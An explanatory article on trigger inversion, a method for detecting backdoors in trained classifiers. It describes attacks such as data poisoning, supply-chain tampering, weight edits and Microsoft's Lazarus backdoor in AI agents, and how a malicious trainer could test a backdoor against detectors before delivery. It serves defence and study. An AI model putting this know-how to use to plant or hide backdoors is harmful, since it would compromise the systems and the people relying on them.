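# Trigger inversion: detecting backdoors in trained neural networks

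## What a backdoored classifier is

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular change, called the trigger, which makes it produce the output the attacker chose. Trigger inversion is a method for checking a trained model for a backdoor when the defender does not know what the trigger looks like or whether one exists. It began with image classifiers, which are still the easiest examples for understanding how it works.

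### The classifier and its gradients

A classifier is a function from inputs to label scores. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers, writes it as $F_\Theta : \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}^M$. The input $x$ is a picture flattened into a list of $N$ numbers. The output is a list of $M$ scores that behave like probabilities, one per label, and the model's answer is the label with the highest score. $\Theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For example, the traffic-sign model that Wang, Yao and colleagues built for *Neural Cleanse* (2019), the paper that introduced trigger inversion, sorts colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into 43 kinds of sign, so $N$ is 3,072 and $M$ is 43.

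Training means choosing the weights. The trainer has pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ that is large when the score for the correct label is low. The aim is to find weights that make the total loss small:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

In practice nobody minimizes the loss exactly, so trainers use gradient descent to lower it in small steps. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Then they shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

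The loss depends on the picture just as much as on the weights, though. Someone who holds the finished model can freeze $\Theta$ and ask how the loss would change if each pixel moved a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the gradients for the weights, supplies these as well, and cheaply, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Put any label $t$ into the loss, correct or not, and the step

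$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x), t\big)$$

with a small step size $\alpha$, changes the picture instead of the model, and moves it towards something the model will label $t$. Trigger inversion consists largely of steps like this one. They are available because an image network is differentiable all the way from its scores back to the pixels. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, describe this property as a boon to trigger inversion, and contrast it with language models, whose input is a string of discrete tokens.

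### A white square on a traffic sign

Wang and colleagues backdoored the traffic-sign model by pasting a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of some training pictures, changing the labels of those pictures to one label picked at random, and training as usual. The resulting network assigns that label to almost any sign when the square is in the corner of the picture. An attacker who controls the model can also tamper with it directly instead of poisoning the training data.

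The square is the trigger, and the label it forces is the target label. A clean sample is a picture without the square, together with its correct label, and defenders normally have some of these. If $x$ is a clean picture with correct label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the same picture with the trigger added, the attacker wants the model to answer $y$ on $x$ and the target label $t$ on $\tilde{x}$. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. For the traffic-sign model, it was 97.40%.

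An attacker can also limit the trigger's effect to certain inputs. Gu and colleagues trained a detector for US road signs to classify stop signs, and only stop signs, as speed-limit signs when they bore a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The trigger worked on 90.3% of the stop signs in their test set. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The first inversion methods assumed a simpler case, in which one trigger makes the classifier give inputs of every class the same target label.

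These experiments date from 2017 and 2019 and used small networks, but later studies often use similar test cases. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers proposing backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. The white square is therefore fairly representative of the research literature, but less so of what a careful attacker would choose now.

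### Why test accuracy says nothing about it

The obvious way to check someone else's model is to measure its accuracy on clean samples. On that test, the backdoored traffic-sign model scored 96.51%, and a version that Wang and colleagues trained the same way on untouched data scored 96.83%.

The two figures are so close because accuracy is an average over the pictures in the test set, and none of those pictures contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues ensured this by deliberately choosing a square that does not occur naturally in the images. The model's response to a white square in the corner therefore doesn't affect its measured accuracy, so a model that responds to the trigger every time can have exactly the same accuracy as one that never does.

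The small gap of 0.32 percentage points is no help either, because a backdoored model sometimes does better than a clean one on ordinary images. Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit recogniser in 90 different ways, and its error on clean images ranged from 0.17 points above the clean model's to 0.05 points below it. One of their backdoored road-sign detectors, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, averaged 90.2% on clean images, against 90.0% for the clean model. A buyer usually has no clean model to compare with, only an accuracy target, and an attacker who knows this will keep training until the model meets it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that cruder kinds of poisoning, which aim to make the model perform worse in general, do tend to show up in ordinary performance figures.

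A defender could find the trigger by pasting patches onto test images only with a good idea of which patch to try. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than $10^{115}$ possible patches, even without varying the position or shape. A backdoored model will often respond to patches similar to the trigger too, which improves the odds, but blind trial is still impractical. The gradient with respect to the input makes a search feasible because it indicates at every step which pixels to change and in which direction.

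### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Small changes to an input can also make a model without a backdoor misclassify it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that adding a barely perceptible disturbance to a picture could make an image network misclassify it. The researchers found the disturbance by maximising the network's prediction error. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

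Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple explanation. Consider a model that just multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Change every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average size $m$, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$. No single pixel has changed noticeably, but with 3,072 of them the sum can shift a great deal. Deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and it takes only one gradient computation:

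$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), y)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, this made one of their digit recognisers misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

Nobody had tampered with those networks, and more recent theory indicates that training is not the cause either. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in a convolutional network (the standard design for images) with purely random weights, a single gradient step from a given input flips the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step has length on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector and $d$ is the number of values in it. This is essentially the shortest step that could work. The proof assumes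 a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, and it does not cover trained networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

A backdoor and an adversarial example both use a modest change to the input to produce a wrong answer. An attacker has to plant a backdoor, while an adversarial example exploits a weakness already present in a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor also usually works on more inputs. The white square works on nearly every sign, whereas an attacker normally computes an adversarial change for one picture, and it does little on another. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also choose what the trigger looks like. Gu and colleagues contrast this with stickers that fool sign recognisers with no backdoor, where the attacker has to accept whatever pattern the search produces, even if it is conspicuous. They add that a fix for adversarial examples would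 probably leave backdoors in place, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of an input and treat them specially.

The difference in reach is not absolute, because Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, single disturbances that cause errors on most images without any tampering with the model, and even carry over from one network design to another. A defender who finds a patch that forces a label on many pictures therefore cannot tell from that behaviour alone whether anyone planted it. TrojAI's organisers met this problem in practice. Reese and colleagues call backdoors and adversarial examples "very similar" in behaviour, and report that the test team trained its models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, so that planted triggers would stand out more. False positives still remained a major problem throughout the programme, and many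 of them turned out to be ordinary classification errors.

### When a defender can act

A defender can intervene before or during training, on the finished model, or on each input once the model is in use. The choice depends mostly on what the defender has access to.

Intervening before or during training requires the training data, and usually control of the training run. A defender with only the data can look for examples that differ from the rest and remove them. Vassilev and colleagues note that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. A defender who also controls the run can intervene during training. For example, Anti-Backdoor Learning, as summarised in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), uses the loss on individual examples to isolate suspicious ones during training,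 then reverses the direction of gradient descent on them so that the model unlearns what it learned from them. Someone who downloads a model that a stranger has already trained can't use any of these methods.

A defender can also check inputs as they reach the running model. The best-known such check, STRIP (2019), blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. For an ordinary sign, the predictions vary with the clean picture used. If the incoming picture carries a trigger, the trigger tends to override the other content and keep the prediction on the target label. STRIP measures this variation by the entropy of the scores, which is near zero when almost all the probability is on one label and largest when it is spread evenly. *TimeGuard* (2026) describes current checks similarly, as measuring the consistency or entropy of predictions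 when the defender perturbs the input or runs it through several variants of the model. These checks require extra computation on every input, under a time limit, for as long as the model is in service. They also cannot detect a backdoor until an attacker uses the trigger, so they cannot establish in advance that a model has no backdoor.

The remaining option is to inspect the finished model without its training data, which is called post-training detection. For this, Wang and colleagues said they needed the trained network, a set of correctly labelled samples and some computing power. A gradient-based search needs the network's weights, so a customer who can only send queries to a model on somebody else's server can't run one.

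Most research has gone into defences that act after training. They make up nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues, apparently including checks on incoming inputs, for which the survey has no separate stage. Another 33% act during training. Abad and colleagues think the emphasis on defences after training is a mistake, because the attack has already succeeded by then and earlier intervention could be more effective. This is a fair criticism for organisations that train their own models. But many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the data or the training run, so they can't intervene earlier. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason TrojAI focused on finished models.

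Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), who present a later trigger-inversion method called *UNICORN*, also argue that defences during training only help when the backdoor arrives through poisoned data, while inspecting the finished model applies equally when the supplier planted the backdoor deliberately. The inspector does not need to know the target label, because they can try every label in turn.

Trigger inversion inspects a trained classifier for a backdoor. For each label, the defender uses gradients with respect to the input to search for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to clean samples of all the other labels. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, the defender treats that change as a likely trigger and flags the model as backdoored.

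## Two ways a backdoor gets in: poisoned data and tampered models

Trigger inversion requires a trained model and some clean samples, but no information about where the model came from. Many other defences work only if the backdoor was introduced in a particular way. In data poisoning, the attacker alters some training examples, and the victim unknowingly trains the backdoor into their own model. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker trains or alters the model itself before the victim receives it.

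### Poisoned training data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried to find out how little knowledge and access an attacker needs. Their attacker can only add a few labelled examples to the training data. The attacker does not know the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), has not seen the rest of the training set and does not interfere with the training run. In their example, a company controls its doors by face recognition, and the attacker is an intruder or a member of the team that collects the data. The attacker wants the system to mistake them for an employee who can enter most of the rooms.

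The victim trains as usual. If $x_i$ are the honest pictures with correct labels $z_i$, and $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$ are pictures with the trigger that the attacker has labelled $t$, then training lowers

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(\tilde{x}_j), t\big)$$

and the victim doesn't know that the second sum is there. The poisoned pictures can show many different people and have little in common apart from the trigger, so a network that responds to the trigger can get all of them right at once. A large network has enough spare capacity to learn this without getting noticeably worse at the honest pictures.

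Very few poisoned pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, with a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger. After they added 57 poisoned pictures, roughly one in ten thousand, the trained network identified more than 90% of faces wearing the sunglasses as the target person, with confidence above 0.85. When the trigger was one particular photograph, allowing for some camera noise, five poisoned pictures were enough. In the same year, Gu and colleagues had thought it notable that their attack on a digit recogniser still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned.

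Data poisoning leaves evidence in the training set, if the victim keeps that set, but the evidence can be hard to spot. In one version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues made the sunglasses mostly transparent in the training pictures and opaque only in the pictures used to activate the backdoor. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Someone reviewing that dataset would see 57 ordinary-looking faces under the wrong name, among hundreds of thousands of others.

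The defender can also examine the trained model, but has no clean version to compare it with, because the victim trained it only on the poisoned data. Training a replacement doesn't help unless someone finds the poisoned examples first. Chen and colleagues saw this as an advantage of data poisoning over attacks that manipulate one particular model, which may not survive retraining or carry over to a different model.

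The victim of data poisoning is otherwise well placed to defend themselves. They hold the whole dataset, control the training run and have the finished weights. They can usually collect clean samples too. Even a random sample from the poisoned dataset is likely to be clean. With 57 poisoned pictures in 600,000, a sample of 1,000 contains a poisoned one less than a tenth of the time.

### Models that arrive with a backdoor

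Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it. In the main scenario that Gu and colleagues studied in *BadNets*, a user chooses an architecture and an outside trainer returns the weights $\Theta'$. The user checks the model on validation data that the trainer has not seen, and accepts it if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the accuracy and $a^*$ is the accuracy the user wants. Beyond that, the trainer is free to do anything: add poisoned examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues used some of this freedom. In some of their digit experiments, training on the poisoned data did not converge until they changed the step size and the number of examples per step. A data poisoner can't do this, because the victim chooses the settings.

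This victim has much less evidence to work with. They may still have a copy of the training data, but any poisoned examples are in the trainer's copy. They have never seen an honestly trained version of the weights. They do have the model itself and their validation data, which can serve as clean samples.

Users also download models that somebody else has already trained, and adapt them to a new task by retraining the last few layers. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this. They started from a backdoored detector for US road signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, against 72.7% for a model that started from an honest US detector. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%. (This backdoor was meant to cause errors in general, so it had no single target label.)

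They then edited the US model before the user retrained it, amplifying the signals into the neurons that responded to the trigger. A data poisoner could not have made this edit either. With a twentyfold increase, accuracy on Swedish signs fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it.

Someone who did not train a model can still add a backdoor to it. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who downloads a published model, alters it and publishes the altered version. The paper's hypothetical example is a self-driving network that makes a U-turn whenever a certain sign stands beside the road. The attacker has all the model's weights but none of its training or test data, so Liu and colleagues generated substitute inputs from the model itself. They adjusted an image until the network classified it as a given person with high confidence.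 This uses gradients with respect to the input, which defenders also use in trigger inversion.

They altered five networks, four that recognised faces, spoken numbers, ages or the attitude of a sentence, and one that steered a car. The error rate on ordinary data rose by 2.35 percentage points on average. When they added the trigger to the original data, the altered networks gave the attacker's chosen output 96.58% of the time. The alterations took minutes to hours, whereas training such networks usually takes weeks or months.

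Although these attackers had the model's weights, they could not use just any trigger. An arbitrary logo hardly worked because it had a weak and fairly uniform effect on most neurons, so Liu and colleagues had to choose a shape and then compute the colours inside it from the model. The poisoner in the sunglasses experiment knew far less about the victim's model but could use a commercially available accessory.

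The altered network has the same architecture as the original and differs only in its weights. A defender who can get the original from a trustworthy source can therefore tell that somebody has changed the weights. Without the original, the defender has only large tables of numbers, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can read these the way an analyst can read a suspicious program.

### Edited weights and changed architectures

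An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without retraining the model, by changing its stored weights directly. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, which does this to an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a terminal). According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), the researchers modified fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate in normal use, and the agent still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

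The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account or storage system. An organisation that trained its own model on clean data is therefore also vulnerable. Microsoft had not seen any real attacker use the technique.

The same researchers found that the most capable AI agents can spot such edits when asked to inspect the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents this result alongside the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant of this kind tends to make large changes to a few groups of weights. But Pogorelec reports that reliable detection still requires comparing the weights with the originals.

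An attacker might also change the architecture. The simplest such backdoor adds a small separate network that detects the trigger and a final layer that then overrides the model's normal answer. Gu and colleagues describe this design but rule it out for their own attack, because their user specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts. Someone who downloads a complete model without examining its structure lacks that protection. Reese and colleagues list both weight manipulations and architecture backdoors among the ways of placing triggers in models for the TrojAI tests.

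Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between a model's weights and the code that runs them, and notes that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against this. Trigger inversion doesn't help, because the malware does its damage before the model classifies anything.

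### Where to draw the line

Researchers do not agree on which attacks belong to which route. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues cite *BadNets* as an example of data poisoning and the Trojaning Attack as a supply-chain attack. The data-poisoning label fits the technique in *BadNets*, since Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning training data. But *BadNets* could also count as a supply-chain attack, since the trainer did the poisoning and the paper's full title refers to the "Machine Learning Model Supply Chain".

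In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues classify backdoors by when they are inserted. A malicious or compromised contractor inserts the backdoor during training, or a third party adds it afterwards to a model that the user then downloads. Microsoft's security researchers use "supply chain" broadly in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), applying it to poisoned datasets as well as poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.

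The choice of defence depends on whether the attacker ever controlled the model. If the victim trained it and nobody else changed the weights, the attacker can only have poisoned the data. If the attacker trained the model or changed it afterwards, the victim faces a supply-chain attack, even if the attacker inserted the backdoor by poisoning their own copy of the data. By this definition, *BadNets* describes a supply-chain attack carried out mainly by data poisoning.

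Both routes are still a concern for models in use today. Minnich and colleagues warned on November 12, 2026 that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead to remote code execution, where the attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Their subject is coding agents, which often have permission to run commands, so a backdoor in one can do more damage than a misread traffic sign. The warning does not establish how often such attacks happen. Developers can't easily avoid the risk, because they rely on public datasets and on models trained by others, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet them all.

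### What each defence needs

Data poisoning and model tampering leave the defender with different materials, which largely determine which defences are possible. The entries below cover only whether a defence can be used, and a defence that can be used may still fail.

| Defence | Data poisoning | Supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Possible: the victim has the training set, and the poisoned examples are in it. | Not possible: a downloaded model does not come with its training set, and a trainer's poisoned examples stay with the trainer. |
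| Robust training | Possible: the victim runs the training and can limit the effect of suspicious examples. | Not possible: the attacker ran the training, or changed the weights after it had finished. |
| Post-training inversion | Possible: the victim has the model and can collect clean samples. | Possible: the victim has the model and can collect clean samples, although the attacker may have built the model to resist inspection. |
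| Run-time input checks | Possible: the attacker must eventually submit an input with the trigger, and the victim can check it. | Possible: the attacker still has to submit the trigger, although they may have trained the model to get past the check. |

The entry on filtering for supply-chain attacks needs some qualifying, because many published models do name a dataset. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that models in online repositories typically come with training and validation data, but Liu and colleagues wrote a year later that people who publish models usually don't publish the training data. Even when a dataset is available, the user can't verify that the supplier trained on exactly that data. If somebody edited the weights after training, the model could have a backdoor even though every example in the dataset is clean.

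Robust training has a similar gap. A user who adapts a downloaded model controls that last stage of training and can make sure it adds no new backdoor. But if the downloaded model already has a backdoor in its weights, ordinary retraining on clean data may not remove it, as the experiment with Swedish signs showed.

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original, as Microsoft recommends, can reveal that someone tampered with a published model. It doesn't help against data poisoning or backdoors added during outsourced training, because in those cases no clean original exists.

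### Same weights, same verdict

Trigger inversion is possible on both routes because of what it takes as input. Write $f$ for the architecture, $\Theta$ for the weights, $S$ for the clean samples and $\omega$ for any random choices, such as the starting point of the search. The detector's verdict is then a function of these four things:

$$V = D(f, \Theta, S, \omega)$$

Trigger inversion does not take the model's history as an input. Suppose one network got its weights because its owner trained it on poisoned data, and a second has exactly the same weights because a malicious supplier copied them in by hand. If the defender uses the same samples and random choices for both, every gradient is identical, so the search recovers the same trigger for each label and the verdict is the same. A data filter does take the training set as an input, so its result can change even when the model does not.

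This supports the claim in *UNICORN* that trigger inversion suits both routes. Some experimental evidence also supports it. *Neural Cleanse* reports that its method was highly effective against backdoors planted by the methods of *BadNets* and the Trojaning Attack, whether or not the attacker had used the original training data. However, both attacks are older than trigger inversion, so neither was designed to evade it.

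The clean samples are the only input to trigger inversion that can depend on how the backdoor got in. If a victim of data poisoning accidentally includes one or two poisoned pictures, the effect is small, because the search looks for a change that works on most of the samples. For someone who downloads a model, using the validation set that came with it is riskier, because the supplier chose it. Collecting and labeling their own samples is safer.

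### Why success can still depend on the route

The argument compares two models with the same weights. In practice, attackers on different routes produce different weights, and some backdoors are harder to find than others. For a route $r$, the probability that the detector flags a backdoored model is

$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid r) = \sum_{\Theta} \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \Theta)\,\Pr(\Theta \mid r)$$

if one keeps the architecture fixed and averages over the choice of samples. The first factor does not depend on the route, but the second does. If one route tends to produce models that the detector misses, its detection rate on that route will be lower, even though it treats any given model the same way.

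A malicious trainer who has the training data can do everything a data poisoner can, by adding the same poisoned examples and then training exactly as the victim would have. The reverse is not true. If $P$ is the set of models a data poisoner can bring about and $T$ is the set a malicious trainer can produce, then $P$ is contained in $T$, and so

$$\min_{\Theta \in T} \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \Theta) \;\leq\; \min_{\Theta \in P} \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \Theta)$$

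The trainer's best-hidden backdoor is at least as hard to detect as the poisoner's, and it will often be harder because the trainer can see the finished model. A trainer who expects the customer to use trigger inversion can run the same test before delivery and withhold any model in which it finds the backdoor. The poisoner has to choose examples in advance, without knowing what model will be trained on them, and may never see its weights. For certain specially constructed models, researchers have proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

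This inequality concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that supply-chain backdoors are harder to find on average. Many supply-chain attackers have less control than a malicious trainer. Liu and colleagues' attacker starts from a model someone else trained, has no training data, and has to use a trigger that suits the existing neurons. There is no general reason to expect the resulting backdoor to be better hidden than one from poisoned data. A backdoor can also escape a detector for reasons unrelated to how it was inserted. For example, its trigger may warp the whole image when the detector only searches for small patches.

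Like trigger inversion, a scanner that Microsoft described in February 2026 examines only the finished model, but it may not work equally well for every way of planting a backdoor. The scanner reconstructs likely triggers in language models, and it needs the model files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It first prompts the model to reproduce memorised text, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to train the backdoor into them. A model whose backdoor was planted by editing its weights directly, as in Lazarus, never trained on such examples, so this first stage would presumably have nothing to recover.

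Gradient-based inversion avoids this problem because it does not rely on memorised examples, but it needs the gradients to lead towards the trigger. An attacker who only poisons the data for ordinary training has little control over whether the gradients do this, while one who sets the weights or designs the architecture can try to prevent it.

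## How the search for a trigger works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang and colleagues) treats the search for a trigger as one minimisation problem, with a penalty that keeps the trigger small. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) notes that most later methods build on it.

### Stamping a trigger onto an image

A patch trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the stamped image is

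$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A pixel keeps its original colour where the mask is 0, takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1, and becomes a blend of the two for values in between. The mask has no channel index, so it blends a pixel's red, green and blue values in the same proportion.

Here is the calculation for a grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

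$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 100 \\ 50 & 80 \end{pmatrix}, \quad m = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 170 \\ 250 & 255 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top two pixels keep their values, 200 and 100, because the mask is 0 there. The bottom left pixel becomes $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 250 = 150$. The bottom right becomes $0 \times 80 + 1 \times 255 = 255$. So

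$$x' = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 100 \\ 150 & 255 \end{pmatrix}$$

Stamping the same trigger onto a second image whose pixels are 10, 20, 30 and 40 changes them to 10, 20, 140 and 255. The bottom right pixel is white in both stamped images, while the bottom left still depends partly on the original image. The pattern's values of 30 and 170 don't affect either result.

The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask values, written $|m|$ and known as the L1 norm of the mask. In this example it is 1.5. The white square on the traffic signs has a mask of 1 at 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else, so its size is 16.

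### What the search minimises

For a possible target label $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean samples, the search looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $f$ is the model, with its weights frozen. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y_t$. The loss on an image is 6.9 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.001, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. The sum uses one mask and one pattern for all the images, so it is low only if the same trigger works on nearly all of them.

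Without the second term, the search could trivially succeed by setting the mask to 1 everywhere and using an ordinary picture of the target class as the pattern. This would produce the target label on any model, backdoored or not. Each fully replaced pixel adds $\lambda$ to the total loss. The penalty depends only on the mask, so bright and dull colours incur the same penalty.

If $\lambda$ is too low, the trigger is larger than necessary, and if it is too high, the solution with the lowest loss is an empty mask that changes no predictions. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the final trigger gives more than 99% of the clean images the target label. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes one such rule for the penalties in its own version of the search. The search starts with small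 weights and measures how often the current trigger succeeds. When the success rate reaches the threshold, it multiplies the weights by a fixed factor, and otherwise it divides them by that factor, until the penalty terms settle.

Holding the success rate near a fixed level also makes different labels comparable. If one label had a small trigger that worked on 60% of images and another had a larger trigger that worked on 99%, it would be hard to tell which label is easier to force.

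### Why the mask is continuous

The attacks that existed in 2019 used masks containing only zeros and ones. Searching directly for such a mask is impractical because there are more than $10^{34}$ ways to choose 16 pixels from the 1,024 in a traffic-sign image. A mask value that can only be 0 or 1 also has no gradient to indicate which choice to try next. Allowing values between 0 and 1 solves both problems.

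Write $J$ for the whole expression being minimised. The chain rule gives its gradients:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_{i,j}} = \lambda + \sum_{x \in X} \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_{i,j,c}}\,\big(\Delta_{i,j,c} - x_{i,j,c}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \Delta_{i,j,c}} = m_{i,j} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_{i,j,c}}$$

The first equation shows how the search selects pixels. The constant $\lambda$ pushes every mask value down at the same rate. A mask value rises only if moving its pixel towards the pattern's colour lowers the total loss faster than $\lambda$ raises the penalty, so the mask values of pixels that contribute little shrink towards zero.

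In the second equation, the gradient for a pixel's colour is proportional to its mask value, so at a mask value of 0.01 the colour receives a hundredth of the gradient it would receive at 1. This can slow the search, because raising the mask value doesn't lower the loss where the colour is wrong, and changing the colour hardly affects the loss where the mask value is near zero. Wang and colleagues use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each variable, but this doesn't remove the dependence. Tao and colleagues later redesigned the search to avoid it.

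The search runs once for every label, so the traffic-sign model needs 43 searches. Each search produces a trigger and its size. An outlier test then checks whether any size is suspiciously small.

To find a backdoor that affects only one class, such as stop signs, Wang and colleagues run a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, using only samples of the source label. This method detected such a backdoor in a digit recogniser. A model with 43 labels requires 1,806 searches.

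### Recovered and injected triggers compared

Wang and colleagues knew what triggers were in their test models, so they could check the search's results against them. Four of the models, including the digit recogniser MNIST and the face recognisers YouTube Face and PubFig, had a white square trigger planted by data poisoning, as in *BadNets*. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face recognisers from the Trojaning Attack, with triggers that cover about 7% of the image.

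| Model | Injected size | Recovered size | Activation, recovered relative to injected | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 89% | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 89% | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 86% | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 74% | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 47% | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 50% | 0.117 |

In the four poisoned models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the injected square and looked roughly like it. It was a little smaller, except in the PubFig model, where it was less than a third of the original's size. In the models that use colour images, many of its pixels were not white. In the two Trojan models, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image from the original, looked different, and was between a sixth and an eleventh of the size. All six recovered triggers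 still worked on more than 97.5% of images.

The last two columns describe activity inside the network. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly they responded when the trigger was present. The attack still worked when all but the top 1% of the layer's neurons were set to zero. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of that top 1% was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the injected one. Across the six models, the recovered trigger raised the activation to between 3.5 and 7.3 times its level on clean images.

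That comparison doesn't show whether the recovered trigger also works through other neurons. So the researchers took the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one, so that identical sets would score 1. The poisoned models scored between 0.58 and 0.89. The Trojan models scored only about 0.1, which means the two equal-sized sets shared roughly a fifth of their neurons.

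The researchers also tested the match more practically, by using the recovered trigger to repair each model. They retrained the model briefly on clean images, adding the recovered trigger to some of them but keeping the correct labels. In the traffic-sign model, the success rate of the *injected* trigger fell from 97.40% to 0.14%. Retraining on clean images alone left it at 95.69%, so the drop came from adding the recovered trigger. The same treatment cut the success rate in Trojan Square from 99.9% to 3.7%, but this is weaker evidence of a match, because retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.9%.

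Wang and colleagues saw a clearer difference between the two kinds of model when they switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger, setting their outputs to zero. In the traffic-sign model, the injected trigger almost stopped working. In Trojan Square, the recovered trigger's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the injected trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The search had therefore detected the backdoor in Trojan Square but had not found the attacker's trigger.

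### Why a different trigger still exposes the backdoor

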